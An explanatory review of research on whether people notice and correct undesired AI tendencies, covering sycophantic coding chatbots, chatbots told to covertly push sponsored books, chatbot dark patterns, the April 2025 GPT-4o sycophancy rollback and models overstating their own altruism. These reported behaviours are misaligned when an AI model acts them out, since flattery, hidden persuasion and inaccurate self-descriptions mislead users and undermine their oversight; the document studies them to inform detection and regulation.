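# Whether people can recognise and correct undesired tendencies in AI models

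## What it takes to correct a model's tendency

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request. People use them for tasks such as sorting job applications, summarising documents and drafting letters. Training leaves each model with habits, such as agreeing with users too readily, leaning towards certain values or changing what a text means while tidying its grammar. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists asked whether people can recognise and offset unwanted influences, and researchers now ask the same about AI.

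A recruiter might have a model pick the ten best applicants from a pile every week. The lists look sensible, but the model ranks graduates of famous universities higher than their applications warrant. Over a year, those graduates get six places in ten, where an even-handed ranking would give them four. Or a job applicant might ask a model to improve the English in her cover letter. She likes the fluent letter it returns and sends it, but the model has changed "I helped to run the project" to "I led the project".

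Both people are fictional. A *model tendency* is a pattern that recurs in a model's output across many requests. One inflated sentence might be an accident, so the applicant has encountered a tendency only if the model regularly strengthens people's claims.

Whether a tendency is *undesired* depends on who is judging it, and sometimes on when. The recruiter might object to her model's tendency if she knew of it, or she might be content with it while an applicant from an obscure college, who never sees the list, objects. A developer may object to a habit that its users enjoy. A user's opinion can also change over time. The letter writer likes "led" today but may wish it gone once an interviewer asks her about the project. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not this is warranted, could easily lead to such a change of opinion, since people can enjoy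 praise and later regret having acted on it.

The people who object to a model's tendency often aren't the ones who can correct it. For example, an applicant whom a model leaves off a shortlist has good reason to want the list corrected but has no access to it.

### Three routes

*Correction* means anything a person does that reduces a tendency's effect on the outcome. They can adjust their own judgement, edit the output or instruct the model.

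The recruiter adjusts her judgement if she leaves the list unchanged but mentally discounts the famous names because she believes it overrates them. She has to decide how much to discount them, and probably nobody will ever tell her whether she chose well.

The letter writer edits the output if she changes "led" back to "helped to run". Having the text in front of her helps, but she will fix only what she notices, and the text doesn't show what the model left out. Knowing something about the system may not help her much. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), an experiment on writing cover letters with an AI assistant, researchers gave participants one of two mental models of the assistant, or ideas of what kind of thing it is. The mental models made little difference to how people controlled the text. Their needs at that moment, their opinion of the suggestion and their taste in style mattered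 more. The group given the "structural" mental model wrote letters with more grammar, punctuation and spelling errors by Grammarly's count, but that result deserves some caution because the groups differed slightly in their share of native English speakers.

A user can instruct the model in a single request to ignore universities, or to leave the strength of every claim alone. She or her employer can also put the instruction in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. *Steerability* is how far the model's behaviour moves when a user asks for a change, and how well it does so without changing anything else. For example, an instruction that removes the preference for famous universities might also make the model disregard what people studied there.

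### What correction demands of a person

The best-known account of these demands is about how people adjust their own judgements. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term *mental contamination* for cases where mental processing that a person is unaware of or cannot control leads to a judgement, emotion or act she does not want. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of a law partner, Ms. Green, who interviews a young African-American attorney, finds him arrogant and argues against hiring him. She then wonders whether his race shaped her impression. She cannot check by introspection because, according to Wilson and colleagues, people know the impression they end up with but have no access to how it was formed.

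On Wilson and Brekke's account, a person can correct such an influence only if she

- is aware of it,
- is motivated to remove it,
- knows its direction and its size, and
- has enough control over her response to adjust it by that amount.

Someone who meets all but one of these conditions still gets the wrong answer, or the right one by luck.

Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's *flexible correction model*, which they set out in 1997 after several earlier papers, has much the same conditions but gives people's beliefs the central role. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) describes correction under this model as an attempt to remove influences that a person perceives as illegitimate or unwanted, guided by her own naive theory of how they work. Someone who believes that an influence pulled her judgement up will adjust it down, and vice versa, whether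 or not she is right. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes correct too much, correct a bias that does not exist, or make a real bias worse because they have its direction backwards.

In the first experiment of *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998), 120 students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The speaker had either praised their university over its rival, Michigan, which made him or her likable, or criticised it, which made him or her dislikable. Students who got no further instruction favoured the exams more when the speaker was likable (0.18 on a standardised scale, against −0.35), though the difference was only marginally significant. The others read a request, just before they gave their opinion, not to let factors such as their view of the speaker influence them.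 They favoured the exams less when the speaker was likable (−0.07, against 0.23).

The second experiment shows how a flip can happen. Half of the students had reason to read closely, because the exams might start the following year. The other half learned that the exams were ten years away and had to hold a seven-digit number in memory while they read. The speaker mattered a good deal to these distracted students (12.14 for the likable one against 6.00 for the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to 16) but hardly at all to the attentive students (9.00 against 8.43). The instruction to be unbiased shifted both groups in much the same way, so the attentive students corrected for a bias they hardly had and ended up more persuaded by the dislikable speaker, who had insulted them.

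That is *overcorrection*, which means adjusting for an influence by more than its actual effect, so that the result errs in the opposite direction. The experiment had only 56 students, about seven per condition, and the source was a human speaker, so I would not apply its numbers to chatbots. Its main point probably does apply, since users of an AI model can also rely only on their own idea of the bias.

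Each condition can fail in its own way when the influence comes from a model. Awareness is difficult because a tendency is a pattern over many outputs, and a user sees only a few at a time. Suppose the recruiter looks at one list of ten candidates and finds six graduates of famous universities. A neutral model that gives such graduates four places in ten on average would still produce six or more on about one list in six by chance, so this list alone should not alarm her. Someone else can make users aware of a tendency, either with a *warning* (a short notice that a model may mislead, is biased or has a particular aim) or with a *contextual description* (an account that ties the tendency to the task, to examples or to the user's own values). Experiments with actual models can measure how often people notice a tendency unaided and what warnings add.

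Reading more carefully is no substitute for deliberately correcting a bias. In the first Ohio State experiment, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones, and the instruction to correct did not change that difference. This suggests that weighing arguments and removing a bias are separate kinds of effort. Petty and colleagues also describe an earlier advertising study in which a pleasant mood made people like a product more, whether or not they thought hard about it. Among those who thought hard, the mood made their thoughts more favourable.

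A football defeat seems to have reduced Ohio State students' motivation to correct for their feelings about a speaker. Midway through the second experiment, Michigan beat the university's undefeated team, and the researchers analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions reported much less effort to ignore their feelings (4.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.5 before the defeat), and the instruction to correct had no effect on their opinions. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for strong feelings that they perhaps consider justified. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because nobody planned the comparison. Similarly, a recruiter who privately believes that famous universities produce better staff will see nothing to correct in a model that favours their graduates.

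The direction and size of a tendency are perhaps the hardest things to know about it. *Calibration*, the match between what a person expects of a model and what it does, would have to be good enough to yield a number, and the recruiter never sees the list that a neutral model would have given her. Studies of influences on human judgement give little reason to expect people to guess well. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, quotes Wilson and Brekke's survey of experiments that made people aware of a possible bias. In some experiments the bias disappeared, in others people adjusted too little or too much, and in others they did not adjust at all. One line of work concerned priming, in which, for example, thoughts of kindness lead people to rate a stranger as kinder. When people realised that something arbitrary had made them think of kindness, they often rated the stranger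 as less kind than they normally would.

Even a person who knows the size of an influence may be unable to remove it. If the model's summary of an application left out a relevant job, trusting the summary less won't reveal the missing job. She has to open the application, and she may have only ten minutes for the whole shortlist.

Direct control over a model may help people avoid some of these difficulties. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants corrected a model's wrong predictions by adjusting its internal components and watching the result. By trial and error, one participant fixed a "typographic attack", an error caused by writing inside an image, in four attempts without identifying the problem or the component responsible. Every participant succeeded on both tasks, but the researchers warn against expecting similar success with subtler faults. The participants could also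 see when a prediction became correct, which the recruiter can't do with a shortlist.

### Measuring how much people correct

To say how well someone corrected, one needs three outcomes for the same task: B with a neutral model, T with a model that has the tendency, and W with that same model plus an attempt at correction. The *correction share* is the part of the tendency's effect that the attempt removed:

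**correction share = (T − W) / (T − B)**

The ratio puts different kinds of study on one scale, though it is not a standard measure in the literature. In the recruiter's case, a neutral model gives 40% of places to graduates of famous universities, so B is 40%. T is 60%, so the tendency is 20 percentage points.

| Outcome after the attempt (W) | Correction share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.25 | The attempt made the effect larger |
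| 60% | 0 | No correction |
| 55% | 0.25 | A quarter of the effect is gone |
| 40% | 1 | Full correction |
| 35% | 1.25 | Overcorrection |

At 35% the recruiter has gone five points past the neutral outcome, and graduates of famous universities now have the grievance.

The correction share can't be calculated without B, the neutral value. Petty and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They had no group that read the speech without a speaker, so they could not tell whether the likable man had raised support for the exams, the dislikable man had lowered it, or both. They could still measure the gap between the two speakers, and the neutral value for that gap is zero if likability ought to make no difference. In their first experiment the gap went from 0.53 to −0.30, which is a correction share of about 1.6. For a language model, a researcher has to build or choose the neutral comparison,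 and people who disagree about what counts as neutral will get different shares from the same data.

The measure is unreliable when T is close to B. If the neutral outcome is 40% and the tendency raises it to only 42%, a result of 41% gives a share of 0.5 and a result of 38% gives a share of 2, although the two results differ by only three points. With 400 independent decisions in each condition, the standard error of each percentage is about 2.5 points, so a two-point effect is mostly noise and a share calculated from it is meaningless. The attentive students at Ohio State had this problem, with a gap of 0.57 between T and B on a scale 32 points wide. Even when the gap is large, the measure needs a lot of data. With 400 decisions per condition, a fall from 60% to 55% is compatible with a share anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty in T − B.

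An average can also hide individual errors. Caplan jokes that economists would tend to read a mix of undercorrection and overcorrection as evidence of rationality. If half of recruiters ignore the tendency and the other half correct by twice its size, every shortlist is wrong even though the average share corrected is 1.

A share of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the right candidates are on the list. Suppose the model gives 60 of 100 places to graduates of famous universities, and 20 of those 60 owe their place to the tendency alone. A recruiter who replaces those 20 with the stronger candidates they displaced brings the proportion from famous universities down to 40%. A recruiter who picks 20 of the 60 at random and replaces them with candidates from other universities also brings it down to 40%, so both score 1. But the random method removes, on average, only about 7 of the undeserving candidates,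 along with about 13 good ones.

These recruiters differ in *discernment*, which means rejecting the model's bad output while still using its good output. A study can measure it by counting how often people accept good recommendations and how often they reject bad ones. Counting only the bad ones would detect *overreliance* (accepting output that is wrong or does not fit the user's aims), but someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

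European law already relies on people to correct AI systems. *Article 14* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output) and override that output. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Only an experiment can show whether the recruiter changes the shortlist in the right places, because a checklist can confirm only that she has the power to change it.

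## Whether people notice a tendency while using a model

People can miss a model's tendency even when it ruins their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and asked them to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. The programs learned from examples to predict people's income and the quality of wine. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were far from expert. Each program contained four planted errors, and the students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, with a different chatbot for each.

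Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A hidden first step identified any mistaken belief behind a student's question. One chatbot then usually corrected the belief, while the other was instructed to be sycophantic and usually went along with it. For example, a student might ask how to fix "underfitting", meaning that a program is too simple to capture the pattern in its data. If the program had the opposite fault, the sycophantic chatbot would tend to help with the wrong problem. The chatbots behaved much alike when a question contained no mistake, so the researchers had the students write down their guesses about the errors and encouraged them to start from those.

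With the less sycophantic chatbot, the students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing every planted error would bring. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and some made the program worse. They brought mistaken beliefs to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree, so the difference probably came from the chatbots' advice.

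Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed. When the researchers asked them afterwards to describe any differences, 12 had noticed none. Five mentioned something unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Seven described something like sycophancy, for example that one chatbot kept reinforcing their ideas. The paper's headline figure of 71% of students failing to notice the sycophancy combines the 12 and the five.

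The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they rated the less sycophantic one higher for suggesting alternatives and thought their program had improved more with it. They evidently noticed some of the difference, but often attributed it to something other than sycophancy. One student attributed a poor result to having asked uninformed questions. Another noticed that the sycophantic chatbot "just validated my ideas", but added that the way they had prompted it might have caused this.

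Students also noticed the tendency too late to correct for it during the task. In an interview afterwards, one of the seven said that the sycophantic chatbot "just does what you ask it to do", whereas the other chatbot had offered new ideas. That student had earlier asked the sycophantic chatbot a mistaken question, received irrelevant code and spent much of the session trying to make it run.

Knowing about sycophancy in general didn't seem to help students much in noticing it. When the interviewers raised the subject, 12 of the 24 students described overly agreeable chatbots from their own lives. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of those 12 had identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The groups are tiny, but eight students who could describe the tendency had missed it in the chatbot they had just used.

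### A chatbot with books to sell

Unlike the students, a shopper who asks one chatbot for advice has no second chatbot to compare it with. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the one they chose. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored". People who ignored sponsorship would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, which gives the experiment an unusually clear baseline.

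Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, it was told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The last two versions had the same instructions, but one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other was also told to hide its intent.

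| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

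After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion, and those who had then named the products they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the proportion of named products that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who perceived no bias. It therefore combines noticing bias with identifying the sponsored products, which Salvi and colleagues also report separately. When the chatbot persuaded people without a label, only 22.3% perceived any bias, but 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. With covert persuasion, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%.

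Even 22.3% may overstate participants' ability to notice bias. Roughly one person in ten (calculated from the published figures) also reported bias in each of the two conditions without persuasion, and those people named sponsored products not much more often than chance. Some of the suspicion in the other conditions may also have come from general wariness of online shops. The survey question was directly about bias, which gave participants a hint.

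Covert persuasion, which Salvi and colleagues describe as nearly invisible, was harder to detect than open persuasion but also weaker. Compared with the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points and the detection score by 14.3, while covert persuasion raised them by 13.8 and 5.9. In both cases, detection rose by about 0.4 points for each point of influence, so the instruction to hide seems to have reduced detection mainly because the chatbot persuaded fewer people.

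The score for the labelled chatbot is also ambiguous. It was only 35.1%, even though every promoted book carried a label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen the labels without treating them as evidence about the chatbot's advice. If so, some participants knew which books were sponsored but said they perceived no bias.

The researchers also tested whether people would keep the book they had chosen once they knew about the promotion. They first offered each participant one dollar in place of the book, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. Then they explained the purpose of the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and repeated the offer. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search page, which could be chance, and by 3.2 points among those whose chatbot only listed sponsored books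 first. It fell by about 5 points with each kind of persuasion.

These changes are small, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But the test could detect only some kinds of regret, because participants could take the dollar but couldn't exchange the book for one they might have preferred without the chatbot's influence. Most had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up, so a fall of 5 points is about one in seven of those who had kept theirs. People with an unsponsored book also had little reason to reconsider. If the whole fall after open persuasion came from the 61% who had chosen a sponsored book, it was about 8 points among them.

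### When people see two replies side by side

People are much better at noticing a manipulative reply when they can compare it with a neutral one. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied dark patterns in chatbots. The term comes from web design, where it means a layout that tricks or pressures people, such as a hidden opt-out. They showed 11 short scenarios to 34 people, all under 30. Each scenario had a user's request to a chatbot and two replies to it, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

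| Dark pattern | Recognised by |
|---|---|
| Sexual role-play with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Product links that nobody asked for | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding a simple answer | 19 of 34 |
| Exaggerated praise | 17 of 34 |
| Using source material without disclosing it | 15 of 34 |

The paper's two overall totals disagree (82.9% of all cases, and an average of 7.5 out of 11 patterns, or about 68%), so the counts for individual patterns are safer to rely on. But each pattern appeared in only one scenario. The praise, for example, was about a user's IQ, and people might react differently to praise for an essay.

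Product promotion is the most useful case for comparison, because the bookshop experiment tested something similar. In Shi and colleagues' study, 91% of participants recognised it, while only 22.3% of book buyers perceived any bias in a chatbot that was openly promoting certain titles. The samples and questions differed, but the situations probably explain much of the gap. Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, were asked about manipulation and had no book to choose. The user in their scenario had also asked which colour of light helps people sleep, so a list of lamps with prices was plainly out of place, whereas a book buyer has asked for book recommendations.

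The patterns that participants mistook for ordinary help tended to look like good manners or thoroughness. In one scenario, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were on a spiritual path, and the chatbot praised them enthusiastically. One participant found this "heart-warming" at first, but felt deceived after reading the more careful reply, which advised speaking to a doctor. Others thought a padded answer was helpful. A participant who gave her knowledge of AI the lowest rating on the scale said she would have believed a flattering estimate of her intelligence.

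Bad experiences sometimes made people more alert. One participant recognised invented academic references because ChatGPT had previously given her links that didn't match their content. Another had asked a chatbot for product advice and received random Amazon links. Self-rated knowledge of AI had no clear relation to how many patterns people recognised. Having encountered a particular trick may help people more than feeling that they understand AI, but the interviews are not enough to establish this.

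### How users catch sycophancy themselves

Outside experiments, some users make their own comparisons. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum. They searched for words related to sycophancy, then read selected discussions closely to see how users said they had detected it.

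The simplest method was to watch for stock praise, such as an answer that opens by calling a question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Other users tested ChatGPT against what they already knew. One, who had used it heavily for a start-up, deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Another posed as an irrational, hostile person, and ChatGPT accepted the character without criticism.

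Some users gave the same prompt to several models and found that Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised. Others compared versions of ChatGPT over time, or noticed that it reversed its position when they rephrased a question. A single conversation doesn't show how a neutral model would have responded, so these methods all give users something else to compare the response with. For instance, a user who deliberately submits a bad idea knows that a good adviser would object to it.

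Some stand-ins are better than others. If two models disagree about an essay, one may be too kind or the other too harsh, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A model may also give different answers to the same question by chance, so someone who wants to show that her wording caused the model to reverse its answer should ask each version of the question several times.

Memory of how a model used to behave is a particularly poor standard for judging how it behaves now. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become overly agreeable, but OpenAI dates a notably sycophantic update to late April. The user may have meant an earlier release that month, but it is hard to check an impression of a model that has since changed.

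Forum posts also can't show how common detection is, because only people who thought they had noticed sycophancy had a reason to complain about it. Noshin and colleagues did not test whether the users' accounts were correct, so their study is best read as a collection of methods that users believe have worked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In at least one case, a developer reversed a tendency because enough users noticed it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including reports that the model supported delusions. OpenAI began to withdraw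 the update on 28 April. The next day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow.

OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also thanked everyone who had spoken up. In a later explanation, which Bo and colleagues quote, OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings of single replies had therefore helped to produce a pattern that many users then objected to.

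The episode is compatible with the experiments in which most people noticed nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, by OpenAI's count, so if one in a thousand had noticed the change and complained, there would have been half a million complaints. Complaints from a small minority can be enough to alert a developer, and the public record doesn't show what the typical user noticed.

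The update was also unusually easy to notice because it arrived all at once. Regular users could compare ChatGPT with the version they had used a few days earlier, and they could compare screenshots with each other. When a model has had a tendency since its release, users have no earlier version of it to compare. OpenAI withdrew the update and restored an earlier version, which it called more balanced, but Reddit users were still complaining about ChatGPT's agreeableness in the second half of the year.

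### Why some tendencies are harder to see

A tendency is easier to notice if it produces a visible sign, such as unwanted links or gushing praise. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study treat a chatbot's cheerful tone as a warning that its answer may be wrong. But a model can also endorse a mistake in a sober tone, and it can influence people through what it leaves out.

The book recommendations suggest that a model can influence people by what it leaves out. Salvi and colleagues found that the persuasive chatbots almost always described sponsored books in extravagant language. However, people's choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot hedging its descriptions of the other books with caveats or keeping them flat and perfunctory. These associations don't prove cause, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation. Still, a reader who sees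 a dull description can't tell that the same model would have praised the book if it had been sponsored.

Two studies found no clear evidence that domain knowledge helps people notice a tendency, although one would expect it to. In Bo and colleagues' study, students' scores on a machine-learning quiz did not predict who noticed the sycophancy, though one student said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field one knows well. The sample was small and included only novices, so this is weak evidence about experts. Shi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for people who knew a scenario's subject, but they didn't measure that knowledge systematically.

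Knowledge of a subject probably helps people notice some tendencies more than others. It lets a person recognise that a particular answer is wrong, which helps when a model agrees with factual mistakes. But the recruiter from the earlier example could be excellent at her job and find nothing wrong with any candidate on her list, because her model's preference for famous universities shows only in the proportion of candidates who attended them.

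People also need spare attention to notice a tendency. One student told the researchers that someone who is stuck in their own head keeps following the same path without noticing. In Shi and colleagues' scenario about a simple coding error, several participants thought the padded reply was fine because it contained the answer, while others objected that the padding wasted their time. So a tendency that seems to speed up the work, as agreement often does, may get the least scrutiny.

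The students who used chatbots most were no better at noticing sycophancy, but it reduced the accuracy of their beliefs about the task by less. With 24 participants, this could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, habits such as asking chatbots for alternatives or drawbacks may give users some protection from a tendency they don't notice. Two students said they always do this, and neither was among the seven who had noticed the sycophancy.

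For tendencies that show only in the proportions, someone has to construct the comparison. The recruiter could submit each application twice, once with the real university and once with a less famous one, and leave everything else the same. Suppose the name alone decides the outcome for one application in five. The chance that at least one of *n* pairs gives different results is then

**1 − (4/5)ⁿ**

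which is 49% for three pairs and 89% for ten. A single difference might be random variation in the model, so she should also check the direction. If only chance were at work, five differences would all favour the famous university about once in 32 attempts. To collect five she would need about 25 pairs. That is perhaps an afternoon's work, but it tests only for a preference about universities, and she would have to suspect one before she began.

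## Whether people can predict how a model will behave

To correct a model's tendency by the right amount, people have to predict its direction and size in cases they haven't tested. A recruiter may know from her tests that her model favours graduates of famous universities, but the size of the effect can vary between jobs. The model might raise those graduates' share of shortlist places by 20 percentage points when the job suits a recent graduate, but by only two points when applicants have ten years of experience. If she lowers their share by 20 points each time, she corrects the first shortlist but overcorrects the second.

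### Predicting an AI's choices about money

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested such predictions with money at stake. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy. The choices earned tokens worth $1 per 1,000.

Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, for a busy user with the same problems. They could read the chatbot's instructions word for word, and they earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the true average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, though the researchers did not name it. Its instructions contained nothing about the user's tastes. The task did not test whether people know which would guide an AI better, a prompt or a record of past choices.

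| Decision | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Accuracy | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
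| Tokens given out of 300 | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Tokens given out of 100, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Tokens given out of 100, if the stranger gets half | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 80 tokens each if both cooperate and 70 each if both defect, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

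He and colleagues looked for two errors. *Anthropomorphic projection* means assuming that the AI chooses as people in general do, and *self-projection* means assuming that it chooses as I do. In their model, a person's prediction is

**average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice) + ρ × (own choice − average human choice)**

Someone who predicts perfectly has an *r* of 1 and a *ρ* (rho) of 0. The researchers estimate *r* with a measure of accuracy that compares the average prediction P with people's average choice X and the AI's average choice Y:

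**accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)**

The measure is 0 if people predict their own average choice, 0.5 if their prediction is halfway between that and what GPT-4o chose, and 1 if they are exactly right. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so in every problem the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

The formula ignores direction, so it hides a worse mistake in the 100-token bet, where people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did and it bet far less. In the other eight problems, they predicted the right direction but at most a fifth of the difference. If they had tried to bring GPT-4o's choices back to the human average by removing the bias they expected, the correction share, calculated from these averages, would have been between 0.08 and 0.20 in those eight problems and about −0.22 in the bet.

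Self-projection concerns how predictions differ between people. On the fitted line, participants who gave nothing to the stranger predicted that GPT-4o would give about 22 tokens out of 100, while those who gave 47 predicted about 39. Participants might have been repeating their earlier answers, so the study included a prediction about a gift out of 200 tokens, a choice none of them had faced. More generous participants again predicted that the AI would be more generous. Participants' choices about bets explained far less of these predictions than their generosity did, which suggests that people project a particular trait, such as generosity, rather than a remembered number.

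People also project themselves onto other people. In September 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted other participants' choices. Self-projection was about as strong as before, but the average predictions were much more accurate. For example, the average predicted gift was 24 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20. Individual errors largely cancel out in the average when people judge a group that resembles them, but GPT-4o didn't resemble the participants, so averaging didn't correct their predictions about it.

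People who used AI at least two days a week, or who paid for it, predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately than other people did. This may be because ordinary use rarely shows people what a model would choose on average, let alone how that differs from what people would choose.

Knowing one model might not help much with predicting another. Given 100 tokens to share, GPT-4o gave away 49, its smaller version GPT-4o mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. People's average prediction was closer to the AI than to the human average in only five of 27 comparisons with the three models other than GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may come closer to what people expect. They think self-projection is more likely to last, because people with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same answer, not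 all of which can be right.

People do see some difference between an AI and a person. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged how socially appropriate various ways of splitting money were, and rated them lower when a language model made the split on someone's behalf. But people can hold an AI to different norms without knowing what it will do.

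He and colleagues also show mathematically how poor predictions can lead people to delegate too much. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the ideal one, and a user with no time to study a problem loses 100 on average by guessing. She foresees only half of her model's bias. If the bias is 21, she expects to lose about 110 by delegating (10.5 squared), so she guesses. If the developer reduces the bias to 19, she expects to lose about 90, so she delegates and actually loses 361, which is more than she lost on average by guessing when the model was more biased.

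### Asking the model

A user could ask a model about its tendencies, but models can be wrong about themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but behaved altruistically only 65.6% of the time. Eighteen overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points, while one understated it. The model grok-4-fast rated itself at 89% but scored 56%. Because the gap varies between models, a user can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's rating.

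Reading a model's explanations of individual answers may increase people's confidence more than their accuracy in predicting its behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

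### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

Another approach is to look inside the model. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display for people who design their own chatbot by writing a system prompt. It predicts the chatbot's traits from the model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. The display covers eight scales, such as honest to sycophantic and serious to funny, which gives 16 traits. The researchers calculated the score for each scale as follows:

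1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also wrote 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job.
2. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, responded to every situation under every prompt, which made 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini rated each reply, and the researchers discarded replies that did not express what the prompt had asked for.
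3. The researchers averaged the activations for the replies with the trait, did the same for the replies with its opposite, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a *persona vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. When a user submits a system prompt, the program takes the activations at its last token (a word or part of a word) and measures how far they extend in that direction.
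5. It rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1, where the ends are the most extreme scores that the researchers obtained with prompts written to maximise the trait or its opposite.

If **a** is the list of activations and **b** the persona vector, the measurement in step 4 is

**s = (a · b) / |b|**

If there are only two activations, with a = (2, 1) and b = (3, 4), the top of the fraction is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The length of b is 5, so the score before rescaling is 10 / 5 = 2. The arithmetic is the same for a real model, which has thousands of activations.

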